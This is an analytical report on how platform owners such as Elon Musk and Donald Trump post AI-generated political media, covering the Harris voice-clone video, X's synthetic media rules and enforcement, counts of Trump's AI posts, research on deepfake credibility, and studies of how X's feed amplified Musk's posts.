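# When Platform Owners Spread Synthetic Political Media: Who Can Enforce the Rules

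## What happens when the owner breaks the platform's own rule

Social media companies write their own rules on synthetic media, which means images, audio or video generated or substantially altered with AI. The rules mainly target deepfakes, which show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Company staff and software apply the rules to everyone who posts. The platform owner, meaning the person or family that controls the company, posts under the same rules but also has authority over the people who enforce them. The two main cases are Elon Musk, who controls X (formerly Twitter), and Donald Trump, whose media company runs Truth Social.

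The clearest example dates from July 2024, about three months before the US presidential election. Chris Kohls, a YouTuber who posts as Mr Reagan, took Kamala Harris's campaign launch ad and replaced her voice-over with an AI clone of her voice. The cloned voice calls President Biden senile, calls Harris a "diversity hire" and says she does not know "the first thing about running the country". Kohls kept the "Harris for President" branding and added some real clips of her. He labelled the video a parody from the start, on both YouTube and X, according to *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

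Musk reposted the video on Friday 26 July, eight hours after Kohls posted it, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Shared Misleading AI Video of Vice President Kamala Harris* (2024). He left out the parody label and wrote only "This is amazing", with a laughing emoji. The post had 119 million views by early Sunday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk shared a doctored Harris campaign video on X*, and about 130 million when the AP reported on it. Some users proposed a correction through Community Notes, X's system for users to write and rate notes on posts. No note appeared, and X added no label of its own. By late Sunday Musk had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile. He joked that parody is legal in America and left his own post unchanged.

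### The rule as it stood that weekend

X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) barred users from posting media that someone had faked, altered or taken out of context if it could mislead people and cause harm. X would label or remove a post only if the media was "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated", or the user had shared it "in a deceptive manner or with false context". The media also had to be "likely to result in widespread confusion on public issues", affect public safety or cause serious harm. The policy joined these three conditions loosely, with an "or" followed by an "and", but the natural reading is that X required the third condition plus either of the first two.

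Alteration is easy to establish. One of X's listed factors was whether someone had fabricated or simulated a real person, especially with AI. Kohls confirmed that he had used AI, and two specialists who reviewed the audio for the AP agreed. The word "deceptively" leaves a little room for doubt, because Kohls labeled his work a parody and was not obviously trying to deceive anyone.

Kohls labeled the video, but Musk posted it without the label. X's factors for judging deceptive sharing included whether the poster presented fictional media as fact or gave misleading context about the people in it. Musk did neither in words, since he gave almost no context, but the policy left unclear whether omitting someone else's label counts as misleading context. His laughing emoji suggests a joke, although someone laughing at a real gaffe would use the same one.

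Harm is harder to show. X's examples of serious harm included threats to physical safety, civil unrest, stalking and voter suppression, and the video is far less serious than any of these. But under a lower tier of the rule, X could label a post and reduce its spread if the media could cause widespread confusion about a public issue, such as "social and political stability". So if Musk did break the rule, the likely penalty was a label or less reach rather than removal.

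The rule also exempted memes and satire unless they caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Observers disagreed about whether the video did. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the AP that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though he thought hearing the words in her voice made the video more powerful. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was "certain" that most viewers would not assume it was a joke, because it fed themes already circulating about her. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* called the parody "fairly self-evident" but still faulted Musk for dropping the label. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI faked video of Kamala Harris on X*, Kohls himself thought the satire was so obvious that Musk had not imagined anyone could mistake it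 for a real ad.

The exception depends on how many viewers the video confused, and Farid and Weissman were both guessing at that. Most people who listened to the whole video probably recognized it as satire, but if one view in fifty left someone confused, that is 2.6 million views. A careful moderator could have decided either way on whether the video broke the rule, and a label would have done little to weaken the joke. X had not responded when The Decoder published its article.

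### What X changed in 2025

X has since rewritten the rule. In April 2025 it merged its policies on synthetic media, spam and impersonation into one, *Authenticity* (2025), which was still current in June 2026. The marked-up comparison attached to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) shows that the merger removed or changed policy language, although the company told the state in the same filing that the merger was made "without removing or changing any current policy language".

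Manipulated media now breaks X's rule only if the user has "shared [it] as authentic". The separate ban on deceptive sharing covers only media that nobody has manipulated. X deleted the list of exceptions, including satire, and now allows people to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways". However, X also lowered the harm threshold, so it is now enough that media "can" cause confusion, where before it had to be "likely" to. Overall, the changes probably make a post like Musk's harder to fault, because he never claimed that the video was real. The new policy's list of penalties also omits labels, though X's one-page summary of its rules still provided for them in July 2026.

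### The chain for an ordinary user

If someone with no connection to the company had posted the same unlabelled video, the platform would detect it or receive a report, decide whether it broke the rule, label or remove it if it did, and hear any appeal. Finally, a sanction could come from outside the company.

X Corp., the company that runs X, writes the rule and can rewrite it, as it did in 2025. It told California that it finds violations using machine-learning models and "heuristics", which are text patterns or keywords typical of a kind of violation. Users can also report posts in the app. In November 2026, X showed advertisers labels that would tell users whether and how AI was used in a post, and would give creators more detail to help them contest a label. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported that X relies more on automated tagging because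 it is much faster. Automated labeling is the most promising step in enforcement because it could, in principle, label the owner's post without any employee having to choose to confront him. However, X still decides what the system scans and which labels stand.

Human reviewers decide on flagged posts, unless the model's predicted accuracy is high enough for software to act alone. Penalties range from labeling a post, to removing it from search and recommendations, to forcing its deletion and suspending the account. Under a public interest exception, X Corp. can leave up a post that breaks the rules, but it places the post behind a notice and limits its visibility. A politically prominent owner might plausibly claim that exception, but Musk's post carried no such notice.

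X handles appeals itself, and the process it describes is for authors who think the company was wrong to penalise them. It does not help someone in Harris's position, whose complaint would be that X did nothing. X's terms also allow users in the European Union to take certain decisions to an out-of-court dispute body.

Outside sanctions come mostly from courts or regulators, and X's terms restrict how users can sue. Under X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 9 October, users outside Europe must bring disputes in Texas courts under Texas law. Where the law permits, all users also waive jury trials and class actions. The terms that X Corp. filed in 2025 capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past six months.

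Everything before that last link, except the European dispute bodies, sits inside a company that Musk controls. He has kept that control through changes in corporate ownership since 2024. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that xAI, Musk's AI company, acquired X's parent in March 2025 and that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and the filing warned investors that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes after the company listed its shares. Three officials responsible for public pension money, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, objected in *Letter to SpaceX re*. They put his projected voting power at about 79 percent, on about 42 percent of the equity, and pointed out that only shares he controls could vote him out.

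The AP, Engadget and PetaPixel did not report any order from Musk to exempt his post from labelling. The post could go unlabelled without one, because every employee who might have labelled it knew it was his.

### Whether the terms bind the owner

X's rules formally apply to Musk because he has an account, and X's terms are a contract between X Corp. and anyone who uses the platform. But only X Corp. can penalise an account for breaking the rules. The terms allow it to do so but do not require it to, and they do not promise any user that X will enforce the rules against another. If Musk breaks the rules, he breaches a contract with a company he runs, and that company can choose not to act.

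Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct* summarises an interview that Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, its professor of law and digital technologies, gave to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Zwenne argued that X's guidelines came about partly through pressure from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online platforms, and that the act obliges X to be transparent about manipulated videos. On that view, Musk or X had a legal duty to add a disclaimer, whatever the company's own terms allowed. But Zwenne said, "I doubt that any European regulator is going to enforce it," and he thought the matter was primarily one for the United States.

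The US had little to enforce in 2024. X was one of 20 technology companies that had signed a pledge to fight deceptive AI in that year's elections, but the pledge was voluntary. Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* (2024) took the episode as evidence against letting the companies regulate themselves, which was still, in effect, the federal approach.

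### Why a newspaper is a poor comparison

An obvious objection is that newspaper proprietors have always set their papers' political line, and some have used it to mock candidates they disliked. A proprietor who prints a cruel cartoon of Harris has broken no rule. X Corp. relies on a version of this idea. Its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), written for a case in which X Corp. and Kohls are both challenging a California law on election deepfakes, describes removing and labelling users' posts as "quintessential functions of a publisher".

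The comparison with a newspaper holds up to a point, and a platform owner is entitled to political opinions. But X, unlike a newspaper, promises its rivals and critics something close to a place on equal terms. It says its rules exist so that "all people can participate in the public conversation freely and safely". Harris's campaign also used X, under rules that were supposed to bind her opponents too. If X openly exempted its owner from the synthetic media rule, much of this complaint would no longer apply, and users could judge the service accordingly.

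X also differs from a newspaper in that it mostly carries what other people post, while a newspaper chooses what it prints and is legally responsible for it. The immunity that X Corp. claims in its brief protects decisions about content that third parties created. Musk was in charge of the platform's rules, but he was also taking part in the argument, and his post reached people in the same feed and format as everyone else's, with nothing to mark it as the company's own speech.

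### Four tests for a check on the owner

The Harris case lacked an independent enforcer, meaning a body that can apply a rule to the owner and that the owner cannot overrule, defund or dismiss. Few bodies fully meet this definition, so it helps to ask four narrower questions about any proposed check.

1. Can it start without the owner's consent?
2. Can it see the evidence it needs?
3. Can it change the outcome, for example by getting a post labelled or removed?
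4. Can it survive the owner's displeasure?

X's moderators do reasonably well on the first two tests. Any user's report can prompt a review, and the reviewers can see the post and the rule. They could also have labeled the video, but Musk could have removed the label and fired whoever applied it. The press was more independent that weekend. The post was public, reporters needed nobody's permission to cover it, and Musk could not fire them. But they could not label the video, and the most they got was a pinned post and a joke, after two days and more than a hundred million views. A court would normally pass all four tests, but it enforces legal duties, and X's synthetic media rule is only a company policy.

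## The record of synthetic political posts by Trump and Musk

The Harris video was one post, and a borderline case even under X's own rule. Donald Trump's Truth Social account has a much longer record of synthetic posts, and since 2025 several newsrooms have counted them.

### The counts

The fullest recent count of Trump's synthetic posts is a Financial Times analysis that The Irish Times (2026) carried in May. It found that at least 75 of the more than 2,700 posts he had made on Truth Social since January appeared to use AI-generated material. The method was conservative and probably missed some. Of the 75 posts, 57 came in the first three weeks of May and eight in all of April, which leaves about ten for January to March.

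Over the year to that point, fewer than 3 percent of Trump's posts were synthetic, but the share was much higher in May. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* counted 2,249 posts up to the end of April. That implies about 450 posts in the next three weeks, of which roughly one in eight was synthetic. The synthetic posts tended to come in bursts. On 9 May the account posted a picture of Trump on the deck of a boat, watching warships burn. Nine seconds later it posted a caricature of JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, surrounded by fast food, and more AI images followed over the next 16 minutes.

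Two reviews from October 2025 give lower totals, which differ from each other mainly because they cover different periods. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counts 36 AI posts on the account since Trump's inauguration that January. *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies* (The New York Times, 2025) counts at least 62 since late 2022. At least 19 of those supported Trump's 2024 campaign, which ended before PolitiFact's period began.

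The rest of the difference comes from deciding what counts as AI. The Times ran detection tools and then checked by hand, leaving out anything it could not clearly identify as AI and any real video that had only been run through an AI-powered filter. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, used a broader standard. *On Truth Social, Trump gives official announcements and shares AI slop*, by its reviewers Winstanley and Kaplan, lists about a dozen "apparent" or "seemingly" synthetic items for September 2025 alone. One was a purported CNN clip of Trump dancing, with confetti added. The total depends on whether reviewers include clips like this one, of which there are many more.

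The stricter approach may also explain why the Financial Times counted ten posts in the first three months of 2026, a slower rate than the four a month PolitiFact counted for 2025. Nothing suggests that Trump had lost interest. Burga (2025) reported for Time that he posted more than 160 times in five hours on 1 December 2025, including AI videos.

The figures since May cover single days. Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026) counted more than 40 AI images over several hours on Sunday 26 July. This same-day count by a left-leaning news site deserves less weight than the newspaper reviews, but if it is even roughly right, Trump posted more synthetic images that day than PolitiFact had found in nine months. Forster's *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree* (2026) reported that he made 37 posts in a few hours on 6 September, many of them AI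 fantasies, but did not say that all 37 were synthetic. Boak's Associated Press report, *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* (2026), described that whole weekend as an extraordinarily heavy torrent of memes but gave no number. A full count for 2026 would almost certainly be well over 100.

These figures count posts by account, and it is often uncertain who published them. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told NPR that staff publish some of the posts, working through material that Trump approved the day before. Natalie Harp, his executive assistant, often brings him printed drafts, some taken from other people's accounts. Much of the synthetic material also starts elsewhere. The Dilley Meme Team, a group of pro-Trump content creators, made a video of Trump's budget director as the Grim Reaper, and the Israeli government first posted the image of Trump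 receiving the Nobel Peace Prize. Who made or published the material has limited bearing on who can enforce a rule. X's policy, for example, applied to anyone who shared manipulated media, whoever made it.

### What the posts are for

Of the 36 posts PolitiFact counted, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded opponents and three pushed a message on an issue. The Times, which covered a longer period, found 21 fantastical pictures of Trump, 14 attacks on opponents, 19 campaign posts and seven posts on policy.

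The flattering posts show Trump as pope, king, Superman and orchestra conductor. In one from September 2026, he uses the superhero Green Lantern's ring to build a border wall. The attacks vary more. Some are cartoons, and one from May 2026 put Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool under the words "Dumacrats Love Sewage" (The Washington Times, 2026). Others show real people saying things they never said. In a September 2025 video, a fake Pelosi says she can no longer get insider information for her stock trades.

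Neither review counted the posts that a viewer could mistake for real, which are the ones a synthetic media rule is about. The Times said only that some were likely to mislead, while others were jokes with obvious signs of AI. Misleading posts are hard to count because whether a post misleads depends on the viewer as well as the image, and the category overlaps with the other two. In July 2025 Trump posted a video that included a fictitious arrest of Obama. The video was plainly an attack, but a few Truth Social users asked in the replies whether the arrest had really happened.

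Two other posts belong in the realistic group. In August 2024 Trump posted a fake endorsement from the singer Taylor Swift, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement is his latest embrace*. In September 2025 his account shared a fake Fox News segment that showed him promoting "medbeds", imaginary hospital beds that cure any disease. The Times could not establish whether Trump knew the clip was synthetic.

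Fake audio deserves particular attention because the picture gives the viewer no clue. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 items of suspected AI content, including 66 videos, and in 21 of those videos the suspected AI element was in the sound. Kohls also altered the sound, giving Harris a new voice-over.

### A sombrero and a photograph

On 29 September 2025, shortly before a government shutdown, Trump posted an AI-generated video of the Democratic leaders in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, wears a sombrero and a handlebar mustache while mariachi music plays. Chuck Schumer, his counterpart in the Senate, says in a cloned voice that "nobody likes Democrats". The video was reshared 19,400 times, more than any other AI post Trump made on Truth Social between his return to office and PolitiFact's review. Jeffries called it racist in a television interview.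 Trump then posted that interview with four AI versions of himself added as the mariachi band.

The video is a deepfake because it shows Schumer saying things he never said. It also falsely claimed that Democrats had forced the shutdown to get free healthcare for illegal immigrants. But few viewers could have believed that Jeffries had worn a sombrero, or that Schumer would describe his own party that way. Anyone who came away with a wrong idea about the shutdown had accepted an argument that Trump could have made in plain text.

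The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, is much harder to dismiss as a joke. After federal agents arrested her in January 2026, the account of Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest. The official White House account on X then posted an altered version in which Levy Armstrong is crying. Huamani (2026) described the altered picture as realistic in the Associated Press article *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*. The arrest was real and only her reaction was false, so anyone who had not seen Noem's post had no obvious reason to doubt the picture.

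White House officials responded to the criticism as they had to earlier complaints about cartoons. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that the "memes will continue". David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to present it as a joke and shield the White House from criticism. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, thought that people who spend their lives online would recognize a meme at once. He added that their grandparents might not, "because it looks real", and would ask the family about it. He saw this as an advantage because arguments help posts spread.

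The White House does not own X, so the photograph is not an example of a platform owner breaking his own rule. X's staff could have labeled it without defying their employer. X's current policy bars people from sharing manipulated media "as authentic", and there is a fair case that a government account does that when it posts what looks like a photograph of an arrest its own agents made. Huamani did not report any action by X. If X declined to act, the reason could have been Musk's politics, caution about a government that regulates his companies, or a narrow reading of the rule, and we cannot tell which from the photograph alone. The episode does establish that officials will post a realistic fake about a private citizen and defend it with the same words they use for a cartoon.

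An owner posted the sombrero video on his own platform, but it deceives few people, if any. The photograph could deceive almost anyone but does not involve an owner. The medbed clip is the closest Trump has come to combining ownership with deception. It was a realistic fake news report on a health subject, and he posted it on a service his own company runs.

### Who controls Truth Social, and what came down

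Trump Media & Technology Group owns Truth Social. In December 2024 Trump moved his shares, then a little over half of the company, into a revocable trust, which he can cancel, with his eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., as sole trustee. Sales of new shares had cut the holding to roughly two fifths by the end of 2025, but it was still by far the largest. A merger that the company agreed to in December 2025 was due to dilute it further. Trump does not run the company day to day, but the platform owner is the Trump family, at least for the period of the October 2025 counts.

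According to a 2023 securities filing reported by NPR, Trump's agreement with the company generally requires him to post on Truth Social first and wait six hours before putting the same post on another site. The clause is meant to give Truth Social a head start on the traffic. NPR emailed the company's press team to ask whether the agreement was still in force, but the email bounced.

Three of Trump's synthetic or partly synthetic posts have come down after publicity. The medbed video disappeared soon after he shared it in September 2025. In February 2026 the account posted a video about voter fraud that ended with a racist clip of Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Leavitt first told reporters to "stop the fake outrage". The White House then said a staff member had posted the video by mistake. Trump said he had not watched it to the end and declined to apologize. In April he posted an image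 of himself as a Jesus-like figure, which upset some of his allies on the religious right. He said it showed him as a doctor. By June that image was gone too, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026).

PolitiFact, the Times, NPR, AFP and the Associated Press all covered one or more of these removals. None of them reported a decision by Truth Social's moderators. They describe Trump or his team backing down, or the posts disappearing. The removals also seem to have had little to do with deception. The Obama clip and the Jesus image came down because they offended people, including people whose support Trump needs. Only the medbed video raised the problem of deception that a synthetic media rule is meant to solve, and Leavitt's only explanation was that Trump had seen the video and posted it. Trump did not back down in the same way over the fake arrest of Obama, and he followed the sombrero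 video with a sequel.

So public embarrassment has some power over the owner, but it is erratic, and it responds to taste more reliably than to truth.

### Musk's posts

Musk's best-known synthetic posts, apart from the Harris video, also date from the summer of 2024. In mid-August he shared an AI video of himself and Trump dancing together, with the caption "Haters will say this is AI". Trump reposted it. A few days later Musk posted an AI image of himself at a lectern marked with the initials of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body he went on to lead, and said he was willing to serve. Neither post was likely to fool anyone, and both flattered Musk, much as Trump's synthetic posts flatter him.

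On 2 September, Musk posted an image of Harris in a red uniform with a hammer and sickle on the cap. He wrote that she had vowed to be a communist dictator "on day one" and asked, "Can you believe she wears that outfit!?" Two weeks earlier, Trump had posted a fake picture of Harris addressing a Soviet-style rally.

The uniform post is in one respect worse than the Harris video. When Musk shared the video, he dropped someone else's parody label and added almost nothing of his own. His caption on the uniform post treats the fake image as a photograph, which, taken literally, is sharing manipulated media as authentic. Most readers on X probably took the caption as part of the joke. But a moderator who excuses Musk for that reason has to excuse every other user who writes a straight-faced caption under a fake, and the rule would then apply only to captions that can't pass as jokes.

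### Whether anyone is fooled

Most of these posts are absurd on their face, so the case for leaving them unlabelled is stronger than their defenders usually make it sound. An Associated Press article quoted by Winstanley and Kaplan called the AI images of Trump "self-evident in their fictitiousness". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Trump was "using satire to make a point" when he posted a video of himself dumping feces on protesters from a jet. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told NPR (2024) that AI is good at turning claims into "metaphorical representations", and he saw the results as a new version of the memes and satire that politics has always had.

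Labels are easy to add, however. In September 2026 Trump shared an advertisement for Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, narrated by an AI clone of his own voice. As The Daily Beast noted, a small line at the bottom read, "The audio of President Trump is AI-generated and used with permission." Schumer did not give permission for the AI imitation of his voice.

Experiments support part of the defence. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested 5,750 Americans with simulated news feeds. Deepfake videos convinced nearly half of viewers that an invented scandal had taken place, but a fake headline or audio recording was about as convincing. This evidence suggests that fake video is no more deceptive than other formats, and that platforms that worry about it should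 worry as much about false text. However, the researchers made their fakes several years before publication, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

The usual reply is that a fake can do harm even when nobody believes it. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told the Financial Times that realistic AI content can change how people see someone even after they learn it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested a similar idea in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted that it was fake. Each of the three experiments had fewer than 300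 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

If this finding carries over from confessions to photographs, a correction would not fully remove the impression left by the Levy Armstrong picture of a woman in tears. The finding is much less relevant to the sombrero video, because both teams tested fakes that a reasonable person might believe. The experiments also measured the effect of seeing a fake once or a few times, while someone who follows Trump's account may see 40 in an afternoon. It is plausible that repetition wears away people's sense of what is real, but these experiments don't prove it.

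There is little sign that Trump's synthetic posts win votes. In a July 2026 poll, 33 percent of US adults approved of how he was doing his job, and the share who strongly approved had fallen to 15 percent, from 22 percent shortly after he took office. Such polls cannot isolate the effect of memes, and his ratings might have been worse without them. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, told Boak that the posts can energize Trump's base but that the voters who decide the midterms would not be "won over with memes". Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press thinks the posts are meant to keep people arguing about the Jesus image when they might be talking about war or gas prices. If she is right, a rule against deception would not address the main harm, because a post can distract people without deceiving them.

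The more serious harm may be that genuine footage becomes easier to dismiss as fake. On 1 September 2025 someone posted a video that appeared to show a person throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official told Time that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. The next day Trump told reporters that it was AI. He added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

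Researchers call the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians gained support, among opponents as well as allies, when they falsely dismissed a true story about a scandal as misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. That is reassuring about the window clip, at least for now. But viewers in those experiments had good reason to trust video, and each realistic fake from an official account slightly weakens that reason.

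## How far an owner's posts travel, and who sets their reach

X strongly influences how many people see a synthetic post on its platform. Its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, can give a post more exposure than a chronological feed would, an effect researchers call amplification. The public view count on Musk's Harris video does not separate his followers from people to whom X recommended it, so the total does not show how much of the video's reach came from his popularity and how much from his company's software.

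Synthetic media rules govern what a post contains, so they barely limit an owner who can raise the reach of his own posts. To find out whether Musk has used that power, some researchers have recorded what appeared in users' feeds, and others have read the code X has published.

### How X builds a feed

X assembles its main feed, For You, each time a user opens it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how this works in the code that X published in September 2025. The process has four stages, and an owner could intervene at any of them.

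The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and X finds the rest by merging about 35 sources that draw on the user's interests and past interactions. A post outside this pool cannot appear, so an owner could gain a lot just by adding his posts to everyone's pool. X already keeps an internal list of "evergreen" posts that can get extra routes into the pool. The published code turns the newest of these routes off by default and does not show who picks the posts or how.

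X then ranks the candidate posts. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or otherwise react to each one. X multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and adjusts the total with further multipliers. An owner could raise the weights on the reactions his posts tend to provoke, or add a multiplier for his own account.

The system also filters posts before and after ranking, dropping duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. If X has switched on the relevant filters, it also drops posts flagged as spam, gore, adult content or violence. An owner could exempt himself from these filters or aim one at his rivals. The 2023 code included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, although the 2025 feed no longer uses them.

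Finally, X mixes the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, which it inserts at fixed positions. An owner could reserve one of those positions for his own post, which would then appear without being ranked against other posts.

The 48-hour limit also means that a late correction reaches fewer of the people who see a post. The Harris video was still unlabelled about two days after Musk posted it. If the same limit applied in 2024, the feed had almost finished recommending the post by then, and a label added the next day would have missed most of its audience.

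### One score, worked through

Take a reply that X is considering showing to someone who does not follow its author. Suppose the weighted predictions give it a base score of 10. The code's default settings multiply that by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow the author:

10 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 5.625

The reply keeps 0.5625 of its base score, so its base score must be about 1.8 times that of an original post from an account the viewer follows for the two to score equally. X can override both defaults while the system is running, so the multipliers in use may be different.

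A multiplier can also be greater than one. The first version of the code, from March 2023, doubled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for viewers who did not follow them and quadrupled those scores for viewers who did. Doubling would raise the reply in this example from 5.625 to 11.25, above its starting score.

How many extra views that brings depends on the scores of competing posts. If the last post to make the feed scored 5, the reply would have appeared anyway, and doubling its score only moves it up the page. If the last post scored 8, the viewer sees the reply only because its score was doubled. Doubling a post's score therefore does not necessarily double its reach, according to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A modest multiplier for the owner could add many views if his posts were often near the cutoff, without looking extreme in the code.

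### February 2023

The best evidence about Musk's own reach comes from two weeks in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. On 12 February Musk said that a fault blocking delivery of up to 95 percent of his posts had been fixed. Within days Platformer reported that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts artificially. On 17 February Musk called such reports false and said work on the algorithm was continuing.

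*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American users between 11 and 27 February. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown the user. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Many people took part more than once, producing 1,730 pairs of feeds.

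Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. He wrote about one in every twelve posts that the algorithm put at the top, compared with roughly one in 115 in the chronological feeds. The US president's account was the next most common in the algorithmic feeds, with 295 appearances. The team measured amplification as the difference between the two counts, which was 1,236 for Musk. The next highest was 144, for the commentator Ron Filipkowski.

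Part of this gap comes from the team's use of subtraction, which favours accounts with large counts. Musk appeared about nine times as often in the algorithmic feeds, but one video account appeared about 17 times as often, with 103 posts against six. His ratio was therefore not unique, although his volume was. A chronological feed is also an odd baseline, because it rewards accounts that post constantly. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the algorithmic ones, and hostility towards Reuters at Twitter is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

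Musk's popularity is a more serious possible explanation. He was in the news and his posts drew huge numbers of reactions, so a system that ranks by predicted reactions would favour him without any special code. But the algorithm did not generally favour famous accounts. The median author in the algorithmic feeds had about 93,000 followers, against 140,000 in the chronological feeds. About 77 percent of the participants were also Democrats or leaned that way, so they were unlikely to be especially keen on Musk. The study has no data from before 11 February, so it cannot show whether his share had suddenly risen. Milli and colleagues concluded only that he seemed to have received abnormally high amplification.

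*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compares the views on each post by Musk and Joe Biden from 1 to 21 February 2023 with views in the first week of that month. From 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's posts rose to about four standard deviations above that baseline, while Biden's showed no such rise. The share of viewers who liked Musk's posts did not change. The researchers took this to mean that Twitter had shown his posts to more people, not that the posts had become more engaging.

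Follower growth does not explain this well, because new followers would not have disappeared after four days. News coverage is a more plausible explanation, since Musk was in the news that week and a hashtag urging people to block him became Twitter's top trend on 15 February. But the hashtag peaked a day or two after views of his posts did. Google searches for Musk also jumped to about 50 standard deviations above normal for a few minutes on the night of 13 February, which is too brief for a news cycle. The researchers think people were looking him up because they were suddenly seeing him everywhere.

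If a fault had been suppressing Musk's posts until the repair he announced, the first week of February was an artificially low baseline, and some of the jump was a return to normal. But the effect of a repair should have lasted, and the jump did not.

The study is limited by its one-week baseline, its reliance on Twitter's own view counts, and its use of Biden as the only comparison account. A president's official posts are not much like those of an owner who wrote more than 400 replies in the same three weeks. Still, everyone, including Musk, agrees that Twitter was changing the algorithm that week, and the dispute is over whether the changes were aimed at him. I doubt the jump was an accident, given how large and brief it was.

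The boost also had effects on other platforms. During those four days, words from Musk's posts spread 62 percent more widely in Facebook posts about him than they had the week before, and 70 percent more widely in Instagram posts about him. The difference on Reddit was not statistically significant. The boost also annoyed people, and use of the blocking hashtags grew more than tenfold.

### July 2024

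Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two researchers based in Australia, looked for a similar break during the 2024 presidential campaign. They compared the views, reposts and likes on Musk's posts with those of other prominent accounts. These counts rose for all of the accounts in mid-July, about two weeks before Musk shared the Harris video, and his rose more than the others'.

The main problem with this evidence is that the break falls on 13 July, the day a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania and Musk endorsed Trump. Political posts of every kind would have drawn more attention after that. The comparison accounts help to allow for this general rise, but not for the extra attention that only Musk received as a famous businessman who had just joined a presidential campaign. He may also have gained many followers at once. Public counts of views and likes do not show which feed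 a viewer was using, so this study is weaker evidence of a deliberate boost than the two from February 2023.

### Where the public code stops

Feed studies can show that an account gets unusual reach, but they can't easily show why. In principle, the code could. The 2025 release has roughly 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they either resolved it or reached something X had not published, instead of reading the code from beginning to end. They then sorted the components into four classes. Their audit covers X's transparency in general, and the last column here applies their classes to whether the owner gets a boost.

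| Class | What an outsider can check | Example | Where a boost could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The 48-hour age limit | Nowhere, if X runs the code it published |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | The multiplier for authors the viewer does not follow | In the size of the number |
| Interface only | That X calls an outside model or service, and what kind of answer it gets | The ranking model | In what the model has learned |
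| Opaque | A name | The list of evergreen posts | In who is on the list |

In the code that actually runs, they found 13 points where they could not trace it any further. Four concern scoring: the main ranking model, an alternative model called Phoenix, the scores that match posts to a user's interests, and the settings behind an account's reputation score. Three involve Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, and three are lists or indexes that X maintains elsewhere, including the flags for some types of verified account. Another is the whole product that supplies videos to the feed. The last two are the ranking weights and the switches that turn parts of the system on or off.

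The most important omission from X's published code is the real values of its 30 weights, which all default to zero. Anyone who ran the formula as published would give every post a score of zero. An owner who wanted to favour himself could have an engineer change a setting or add a name to a list without changing the public files.

Old code causes the opposite problem. X's release still contains parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed never runs, and those parts refer to 36 settings that no longer exist. A critic who found one of the old boosts could easily accuse X of a practice it had abandoned. The published code also goes out of date almost immediately. In 2023 Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository received only two substantial updates in the next two and a half years.

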